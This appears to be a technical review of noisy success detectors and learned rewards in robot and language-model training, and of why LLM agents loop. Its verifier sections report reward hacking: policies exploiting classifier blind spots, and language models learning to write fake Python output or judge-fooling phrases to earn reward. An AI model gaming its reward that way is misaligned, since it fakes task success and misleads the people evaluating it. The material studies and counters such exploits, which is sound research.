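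Even an accurate sensor can produce many false detections. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), an agent moves around an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

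The agent is in a cell without coffee far more often than in one with coffee, so about a third of the detections are false. The same problem arises if a success detector checks many times before a step is complete.

In the 2024 tests, agents that learned their own reward machine often did about as well as agents with a handwritten one, except in the noisiest versions of the two harder tasks. The 2026 study used neural networks for the policies and tested detections that were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM matched the handwritten machine in nearly every office task, falling behind only with 80% correct detections on a task that involved visiting four places in order. A rival method called ISA, which treats every detection as correct, did well in the office with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

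With 80% reliable detections, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three places, slightly worse on four and very badly on five. Parac and colleagues explain that successful attempts without detection errors become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows, and the method needs enough such attempts to find the right stages.

Acting on the detector's latest output can work, even though ISA did poorly. In another test with 80% reliable detections, a version of Prob-IRM treated an event as real whenever its probability was above 0.7. It accepted every detection, as ISA does, yet performed well on a simple coffee delivery. ISA's poor results may therefore come mostly from learning the wrong stages. With the threshold at 0.9, the agent rejected every detection and learned nothing. Keeping a probability for each stage avoids having to choose a threshold.

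Small probabilities can add up until the system wrongly treats the whole task as finished. In this system, an attempt ends once the estimated probability that the task is over reaches 50%. If noise moved 0.5% of the remaining probability to "over" at every step, the attempt would end after 139 steps, well short of the 500 allowed. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, agents with the correct handwritten machine did worse than agents with a learned one. The learned machine built up probability in the final stage more slowly, so it ended fewer attempts prematurely.

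Prob-IRM also has the weakness that Li and colleagues found in the independent update. If the agent stays in one cell and receives the same coffee detection three times, the probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. But when they replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine settled at less than the best possible performance. In this office, the agent observes only its position, so such a classifier would make the same mistake each time the agent returned to a cell. The classifiers also varied in accuracy and missed some events, so repeated errors may explain only part of the shortfall.

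## What does a policy learn from a success classifier that is sometimes wrong?

A policy trained on a success classifier learns to produce whatever the classifier scores highly. If the classifier gives high scores to some kinds of failure, training can make those failures more common, even while real successes also become more common. The harm depends more on whether the policy can reproduce the situations in which the classifier is wrong than on how often the classifier is wrong.

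### Turning a probability into a reward

A success classifier outputs the probability that a picture shows a completed task. One way to turn this into a reward is a threshold, like the 0.85 in *PAKT*. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, which presents a software package for training robots, use the logarithm instead:

$$r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

As a cup approaches the shelf, the classifier's success probability might rise from 0.001 to 0.1 and then 0.9, which would raise the log-probability reward from −6.9 to −2.3 and then −0.1. This gives the robot some guidance before it succeeds, whereas a thresholded reward would stay at 0 until the end.

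The logarithm also magnifies differences that may mean nothing. An increase in the classifier's output from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the reward as much as one from 0.1 to 1, although both pictures in the first pair are clear failures. Errors in such small values barely affect the classifier's training loss.

Both kinds of reward are unreliable on unfamiliar pictures. Suppose the labeled photographs show cups on the shelf, the table and the floor, but never a cup held right against the camera lens. The classifier still scores that picture, and the score may be high. Testing it on photographs held back from the same collection wouldn't reveal this. A robot that moves at random will occasionally hold the cup there, receive a high reward and become more likely to do it again. Such pictures could go from one in a thousand at the start of training to appearing in most attempts by the end, so the classifier's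 error rate on the robot's pictures would rise sharply even though the classifier hadn't changed.

False negatives lower the reward, so they don't attract the policy in this way. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier is safe from exploitation only if its examples of failure cover the whole range of possible states.

### Collecting the missing failures

One early remedy was to add the missing failures during training. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method in which the user supplies only examples of the desired outcome. The software adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set, labels it a failure, and retrains the classifier after each round. If the robot starts holding cups against the lens, those pictures soon count as failures.

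Some of the visited states are real successes, so some of the labels are wrong. This does less harm than it might seem. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of goal examples and visited states, the ideal output for a state is

$$p(s) = \frac{g(s)}{g(s) + v(s)}$$

where $g$ is the state's frequency among the goal examples and $v$ its frequency among the visited states. A cup against the lens never appears among the goal examples, so its probability falls to 0. A cup on the shelf appears in both sets, and if it is equally common in each, its probability settles at 0.5. The real success still has the higher reward.

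Singh and colleagues report that VICE typically used about 50,000 goal images and millions of steps of practice, which is impractical on a real robot. Their 2019 method instead asks a person, at regular intervals, whether the state the classifier has scored highest since the last question is a success. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a common approach, worked less well. The classifier needs to avoid false positives, which can only be among the states it scores highly, but it doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. The questions covered roughly 0.1% of the data, so the team combined them with a version of VICE that could reuse old experience. Robots then learned to drape cloth, shelve books and push mugs onto a coaster within one to four hours.

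Among later systems, SERL offers both VICE and an ordinary fixed classifier, while *PAKT* uses a fixed one. Before training starts on each assembly task, the *PAKT* operator records about 3,000 pictures of failure and 1,500 of success, deliberately including near misses such as a half-inserted part or a memory module touching the wrong slot. This reduces false positives, but only for the near misses that the operator thinks of.

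### When success is hard to recognize

This approach fails on some tasks because even careful labeling doesn't produce a reliable classifier. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues planned for a robot to get better at folding socks by imitating its own successful attempts. Its first policy, trained on 250 human demonstrations, succeeded about 30% of the time, so the team needed a classifier to pick out the successes.

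Mirchandani and colleagues first used handwritten rules about shape and area to judge whether a robot had folded a sock, but the rules had false positive and false negative rates of around 20%. They then trained a classifier on the final images of 200 demonstrations and roughly 700 attempts that they had labeled by hand, and it still had a validation error of about 15%. They tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, but the robot kept producing ambiguous results, such as a sock folded twice into a Z, which is hard to recognize without depth information. They eventually switched to having the robot hang an oven mitt on a hook, where checking the color of a few pixels was almost always enough to detect success.

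If a success classifier mislabels 15% of successes and 15% of failures, then out of 100 attempts with 30 successes, it would accept an average of 25.5 successes and 10.5 failures. About 29% of the attempts it labels successful would be failures, nearly twice the error rate.

The effect of a second round of filtering depends on which failures the detector accepts. Suppose, for simplicity, that the next policy reproduces the accepted attempts exactly. If the detector accepts a random 15% of failures, the share of failures drops to about 7%. But if the failures it accepts are all Z-folds, it accepts every one of them again, and their share rises to about 33%.

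False successes of this kind can also end up in the large collections of robot recordings that other teams use for imitation. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied how many of them a later check could find. A simulated two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that the robot's own simple check had marked as successful, but 238 of the cube attempts and 159 of the peg attempts had failed. Bedi had shifted the objects and varied their friction to cause failures, so these high shares aren't an estimate for real collections.

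A detector that used only the speeds of the arm joints found 97% of the false successes with the cube and 65% with the peg. One that used the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image found 99% with the cube and 94% with the peg. For the peg task, filtering with joint data would have reduced the share of failures from about 32% to 17%, and filtering with camera data would have reduced it to about 3%.

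The joint-data results would probably be worse with sensor noise. They depended on speed differences of around one part in a thousand, which noise could hide, and the simulation had none. Bedi did not train a policy on the mislabeled attempts, so how much they would harm one is unknown.

### The wrong drawer

General reward models such as Robometer aim to replace these single-task classifiers. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced another, RoboReward-8B, which was the most accurate of 22 models on a benchmark with human-checked labels. The paper also reports that more accurate reward models led to better policies in simulation and on real robots, and concludes that benchmark accuracy is a meaningful guide to how useful a reward model is.

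*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies an important gap in that guide. In its main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. If the robot fails but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure. The simulator records what happened, while the reward models receive only eight camera frames and the instruction.

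The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%. The team trained several copies of it on each reward, with 5,040 practice attempts per copy, and tested them on the same 512 starting situations. As a control, some copies trained on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
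|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure differs from zero by less than its margin of error. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than the control (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0), although only the reward differed. All four results would have looked good to a developer who tracked only the success rate.

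The published recipe ends an attempt when Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, the probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. The recipe would therefore be more likely to end an attempt after the robot used the wrong drawer than after it succeeded.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm, which ran the simulation-trained policies without further training. In 120 attempts per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 10 times, the policies trained on Robometer 29 times, and those trained on the simulator's measurement 12 times. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement. The two kinds of trained policy differed in their wrong-drawer rate by 14.2 percentage points, but the size of the effect is uncertain with so few attempts, and the interval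 runs from about 4 to 25 points.

### Why the accuracy looked good

Robometer had passed an ordinary accuracy test on the starting policy's attempts. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.850. This probability is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 0.5. When the test included only wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.539.

The overall figure hides this because it is an average over all the failures. Of the 424 failures, 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, and those were easy to tell from success:

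$$\frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 + \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 \approx 0.850$$

Robometer's scores seem to reflect the type of task but not which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "upper drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher.

### Why successes and failures rise together

A wrong-drawer failure doesn't have to score higher than a success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the behavior it replaces. The argument starts from a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The policy that maximizes

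$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

is

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\tau$ is one complete attempt, $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. In other words, the new frequency of an outcome is proportional to its old frequency times exp(score/β).

The scores and the $\beta$ of 0.5 in the following example are illustrative. The starting shares are close to those in the drawer task.

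| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × exp | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 56.4 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 46.5 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 84.3 | 45% |

The policy chooses both drawers more often, and the other failures become less common. The ratio between the two drawers stays at 17 to 14 because their scores are equal, so further training could not raise success above 55%.

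Robometer's real average scores were similar, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts. The changes in outcomes with training also fit the argument. In runs from a second starting policy, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

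The outcome is worse if the wrong drawer scores slightly higher than the right one. If the wrong drawer scores 0.7 instead of 0.6 in the example, both drawers reach about 29% at a $\beta$ of 0.5. With a much weaker penalty, at a $\beta$ of 0.05, the wrong drawer's share rises to 86% and success falls to 14%, below its starting level. Success can therefore improve at first and then decline as training optimizes the same reward more strongly.

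Luo and colleagues saw such a decline in a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the policy. In two runs, training concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, and success fell in both. Across 26 settings of this kind, the formula's predictions for wrong-object failures closely matched the measured changes (rank correlation 0.89). The formula is less exact when training changes the whole network, because the policy can then learn new behavior.

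### Predicting the failure before training

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In their second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside it. The starting policy picks a cube by its position, so when it stacks the decoy, it does so instead of stacking the red cube. The two scores to compare are therefore the score for stacking the decoy and the score for stacking the red cube.

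Robometer scored stacks higher when they were made with the cube from the second position. The team therefore predicted that training with a decoy of nearly the same red as the target would increase wrong stacks if the decoy was in the second position, but not if it was in the first. In another arrangement, the target was in the first position and the robot trained with both the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer was better at telling the blue cube from the target, and the combined scores favored the target, so the team predicted no increase in wrong stacks.

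All three predictions were right. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement where the problem was expected. In the other two, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%. Training on the simulator's measurement eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements.

The same comparison can check a reward model. A developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, scores them, and compares the average score of each important failure with that of the behavior it could replace. The check was right in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. But it can only find problems with failures that somebody has thought to label, and the team used it on only two tasks.

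### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Training more gently slows the increase in wrong-drawer failures but doesn't stop it. Training the classifier on labeled outcomes, many from policies that had already trained on a learned reward, raised success without raising wrong-drawer failures. Like the methods from 2018 and 2019, this uses the policy's own mistakes as training data.

The team's other remedy needs a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and sends them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer still closed, so the attempt seems to have achieved nothing. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average over all attempts.

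With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer 13 times in 120 attempts. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved did not help either, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

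This repair fixes only one kind of error. It would not help with a cup held against the lens, because the instruction names the cup.

### The same pattern in language models

Language models can learn to exploit a verifier's errors too. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer. They deliberately added errors to the verifier. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at 20.6%.

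| Error added to the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

With "python", the model learned to write something like a Python program followed by a made-up output, rather than insert the word into its usual working. Since the verifier accepted any number, training no longer favored the correct number. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, so it kept much of its accuracy.

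Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect verifier. A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than average.

They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers on another model, OLMo3-7B. "Reason step by" had a negative value and appeared in 13% of the model's initial answers. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the question's instructions endlessly, and accuracy ended at 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar value but appeared in only 6% of initial answers. The model largely left it unused, and accuracy reached 89%. "To the result" had a positive value and was common, and accuracy leveled off at 68%.

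A trigger also has to earn reward reliably for the model to exploit it. When the "python" rule fired only half the time, the model did not exploit it and learned almost normally. When the rule fired 80% of the time, the Qwen model's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps, though it stayed below normal.

A possible explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger earns an average of 0.5 in one case and 0.8 in the other, so honest work earns more once its accuracy passes 50% or 80%, respectively. If the trigger always works, honest work can at best earn the same reward.

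The policy must also find the trigger before it can exploit the error. A related model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

These results seem to contradict *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), which also reported the earlier figures on flipping whole groups of verdicts. Qwen3 8B lost only about two points with 30% of groups flipped, though its performance dropped substantially at 40%. The estimates are quite uncertain (at 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), but the model clearly tolerated a good deal of error.

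Flipping a whole group turns each answer's advantage $A$ into $-A$, so at a flip rate of $p$ the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$. The factor $1-2p$ is the $J$ from earlier, which is positive when $p$ is below 0.5.

The two studies' results are consistent if we consider what a model could gain from the errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so no style of answer benefited more than another. They note that their experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. Egashira and colleagues tested both random and systematic errors on the same task. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's score by 3.4 points. Accepting every answer containing "python" lowered it by 85 points, even though such answers were rare at the start. An initial measurement of $J$ can't predict this difference, because the error rate changes as the model learns.

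A stricter verifier can do more harm than a looser one. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range around the right answer, so that it extended only above or only below that answer. The verifier initially made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up less accurate than with the full range, probably because the reward pushed their answers to one side.

Real verifiers make both kinds of error. The incomplete programming tests mentioned earlier accepted some wrong programs, but the models did not learn to produce more of them. Language models that judge answers are more vulnerable. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to accept it. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became permanent within about 170 steps. When Plesner and colleagues replaced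 their tests with model judges, the best score was 0.871 with a large judge and 0.704 with a small one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each judge had only one run, and the comparison doesn't show which of the judges' errors caused the lower scores.

When verifier errors had made accuracy level off too low, Egashira and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by using a correct verifier at every tenth step. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct verifier at every second step. In most cases the model kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

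Another approach is to retrain the judge on the phrases that fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses on two sets of problems. A fresh search then found new phrases that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

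## Why do language-model agents repeat actions when the feedback does not change?

A language-model agent works in a cycle. The model reads its instructions and the history of the task so far, then requests a tool, such as one that searches a file or clicks a button. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the history. The model's weights normally stay fixed, so apart from chance in how it picks its words, only the text in its context can change what it does next. When an action achieves nothing and the result is the same as before, it adds almost no new information to that text, and the model often chooses the same action again.

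*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks for agents with tools. The agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It calls a tool that looks for an unvisited server, and the tool returns the position (3, 0). The agent should then mark that server as visited, but it repeats the search and gets (3, 0) again. Unlike the output of a stuck classifier, this feedback is correct, and it stays the same because the agent hasn't marked the server.

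### What counts as a loop?

For Chen and colleagues, a loop requires both the same action and the same result. If $a_t$ is the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ is its result, the step is a looping action when

$$(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) \quad \text{for some earlier step } i < t$$

A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count. Their loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

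*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing how agents improve or stall during a task, identifies loops from the state of the environment. An agent completes a cycle when it returns to an earlier state, and a loop is an immediate repeat of the same cycle. The loop ratio is the share of all actions spent on such repeats. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looks for one pattern, in which an agent takes action A, then action B, then repeats both in the same order. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) defines a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial, whatever the results.

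Suppose an agent takes ten actions, and three of them are pushes in a row on the same locked door.

| Study | What the loop rate measures | Verdict on the three pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Share of runs | The run counts as looping |
| *TIDE* | Share of actions | 20% of the actions are loops |
| Luo and colleagues | Share of runs | No loop |
| Zenkri and Brock | Share of trials | No loop |

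A rate of 30% in one study therefore can't be compared with 30% in another. Some of these loops may also be sensible. For example, an agent waiting for a download might check three times and get the same answer each time, which the rule in *DeLoop* would count as a loop.

### How common are loops?

*TIDE* covers 17 models in five text environments. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, spent 32.0% of its actions there in loops. WebShop, in the last column below, is a simulated online store.

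| Model | Frozen Lake | Sudoku | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 9.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The paper concludes that larger models in a family loop less. That holds for Sudoku and the store, but in Frozen Lake the larger Qwen and Llama models looped more than the smaller ones. Large models also looped when operating a screen. Qwen3-VL-235B spent 32.6% of its actions in loops on Android phone tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 1.4% on one set of desktop tasks and 21.6% on another. In these screen tests, an image model decided whether two screenshots showed the same state, so some screens counted as unchanged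 may have changed slightly.

Chen and colleagues found that later Gemini models still repeated actions on 300 CodeGym tasks, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates had been near zero. They ran each agent once with its full history and once with software that replaced older steps with the model's own summary. Long-running agents need something like this because their history eventually exceeds the model's input limit.

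| Model | Runs with a loop, full history | Runs with a loop, summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The summaries began at 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for the open models and at 1,400 for Gemini. Both limits are very low by current standards, so the right-hand column, unlike the left, probably overstates how often agents loop in ordinary use.

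Luo and colleagues tested three older or smaller models. On a 5-by-5 grid with obstacles, Qwen2.5-7B looped in 81.2% of runs, Qwen2.5-32B in 41.6% and GPT-OSS-20B in 32.5%. In WebShop, though, the 7B model looped least, at 8.9%, compared with 29.4% for the 32B model, which often browsed for much longer before buying. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026; the newest they tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

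Runs with loops fail more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 85% and 68%. This doesn't show that loops cause failure, because harder tasks take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat itself.

### What causes the repeats?

One explanation is overconfidence. Before each action, a model assigns probabilities to the possible ways to continue, and the entropy

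$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

is low when nearly all the probability is on one of them. *TIDE* reports lower entropy for actions inside loops than for other actions, so the models seem to be sure of the action that keeps failing. But low entropy may be a result of the loop, since text that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Making the choice more random doesn't cure the problem. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that spreads the probability more evenly, Qwen3-8B's loop rate went up from 57.3% to 63.3%.

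Models may also repeat actions because they copy from their context. In Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), an agent playing Pokémon tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once that history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

*DeLoop* found that Qwen3-8B was less likely to repeat a call when the history included a record of it. The experiment used two versions of each of 300 histories from CodeGym, one with the record of the latest completed call and one without it. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This suggests that simple copying is not the main cause of repetition after a single earlier action, because removing the record should then have made a repeat less likely. The experiment didn't test histories that already contain many copies of the same action, where copying would matter most.

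The same experiment is the best evidence for a third explanation, lost history, because only the record differed between the two versions. The results for whole runs also fit this explanation. With summaries, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the context, close to the 29.0% for the full-history agent. In another 32.1%, a summary had already replaced every repeated call. So summaries seem to account for the additional loops, while something else causes the rest.

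Keeping better records helped surprisingly little. When the summary included a ledger of the actions already tried, 62.7% of runs still looped. Small risks at each step may explain part of this. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each of 15 steps, then

$$1 - 0.967^{15} \approx 0.40$$

so about 40% of its runs would contain a loop even though it used its records correctly 97% of the time.

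Luo and colleagues studied a fourth possibility, that the model has the information it needs to choose a better action but doesn't use it. They trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to estimate from the network's internal activity how far each of the four possible moves would leave the agent from the goal. They then compared the move the probe ranked best with the one the model preferred.

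| Model (grid task) | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model itself ranks the moves, because the probe learned from correct answers and may combine information that the model never combines. But the probe found the right move even where the agent had to go around an obstacle and plain distance to the goal was misleading.

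The team also tried to change the model's choices by altering its internal activity. Pushing the activity along the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect. It worked better to measure how the activity naturally differs between situations where an action is good and situations where it is bad, then add that difference while the agent was running. On 100 new grids, Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 14% to 30% and its loop rate fell from 85% to 64%. For Qwen2.5-32B, success rose from 59% to 68% and the loop rate fell from 41% to 32%. The software also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move, so the change in activity may not account for the whole gain. In WebShop, rewards improved but loop rates hardly changed. Unused information therefore looks like a good explanation for poor choices in general but a weaker one for loops.

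### Why wrong observations helped

Zenkri and Brock found a case where an agent looped less when its feedback was less accurate. The agent had to open a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts that can block one another. When the agent pushes a blocked part, nothing moves, so the next observation is identical to the last.

In a simulated puzzle, GPT-4o received an exact description of the parts, but the reported outcome of each action was reversed with a set probability. It solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when all reports were accurate. Success peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were wrong. Loops were also least common at that error rate, with the share of trials containing them about 26% below the roughly 80% seen with accurate reports. With even more errors, success fell and loops became more common again.

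At a 40% error rate, a report is only slightly more informative than a coin toss ($J$ is 0.2 in the notation used for verifiers). The agent did best at this rate, which suggests it made little use of accurate reports. A false report that a part had moved gave the agent different text to respond to, and it may then have tried another part. Zenkri and Brock regard the improvement as a side effect of errors rather than better reasoning.

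The evidence is thin, with 30 trials at each error rate. On a physical robot, a different model, o1, solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials with either camera images or an exact description, but it took 11 steps to reach that success rate with images and 15 with the description. The team notes that both models are out of date.

### False goals in an agent's notes

An agent can also get stuck without repeating any single action, if it keeps pursuing an impossible goal. The Gemini 2.5 report describes this in the Pokémon run, where the agent kept written goals and summaries of its progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the original game, in which a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent several times decided that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for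 it.

Google calls the problem context poisoning. Once a false statement enters the goals and the summary, the model rereads it at every step and bases new notes on it, so the error can take a very long time to remove. The game never corrects it either, because failing to find an item that doesn't exist looks the same as not having found it yet. In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game, which avoided several such mistakes.

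A rule that detects identical results would miss this problem because the screen changes as the character walks around. The CodeGym results for later Gemini models don't show whether those models still make this mistake, because the tests counted repeated calls, not false goals.

### Loops in the software around the model

Sometimes the program that runs the model keeps the cycle going. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Their analysis program reported 74 cases, and reviewers who read the code confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

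In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, if the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. A model that keeps returning nothing would receive an ever longer list of identical requests. In another project, a planner asks for a new plan whenever the program can't read the last one, but the program discards the error message, which might have helped the model correct the format.

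Most popular frameworks for building agents offer a limit on turns, but developers may leave it out or apply it to the wrong loop. If an agent stops after ten turns but an outer program keeps restarting it until a checker approves the result, the total number of turns is unlimited. In 26 of the 68 cases, the loop could end only if the model produced a certain kind of output. Hou and colleagues don't count that as a limit, because the model's output may be what is going wrong.

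The confirmed cases affect less than 1% of projects, but the search was designed to avoid false positives and could have missed others. It found cycles that the code allows, but didn't measure how often they run out of control. A fixed cap on turns, time or spending would limit the waste in every case, though it wouldn't help the agent finish the task.

### Interrupting a loop

The simplest remedy is to detect repeats. OpenHands, a platform for software agents, marks an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of responding to a stuck agent, along with other remedies, on Qwen3-8B with summarized histories.

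| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Ask for self-criticism when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Penalize repeated words | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |
| Refuse to run repeated calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Penalize loops in training | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
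| Train on the agent's own recoveries | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Ending the run saved about two steps but lost some tasks the agent would have solved, because agents sometimes recover from a loop. Reminders and self-criticism made little difference.

When the software refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, nearly all the loops disappeared from the record. But the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as when repeats were allowed, and its success rate stayed the same. For this model, the repeated calls seem to have been more a symptom of failure than a cause of it.

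### Training on the agent's own recoveries

The method that gives *DeLoop* its name uses the fact that many agents eventually break out of a loop. In the server example, the agent repeats its search but later marks the server as visited. The software takes the history just before the repeat and pairs it with two actions: the repeat, $y^-$, and the first later action that isn't a loop, $y^+$. Finding these pairs requires no human labels and no success signal. Training then minimizes

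$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

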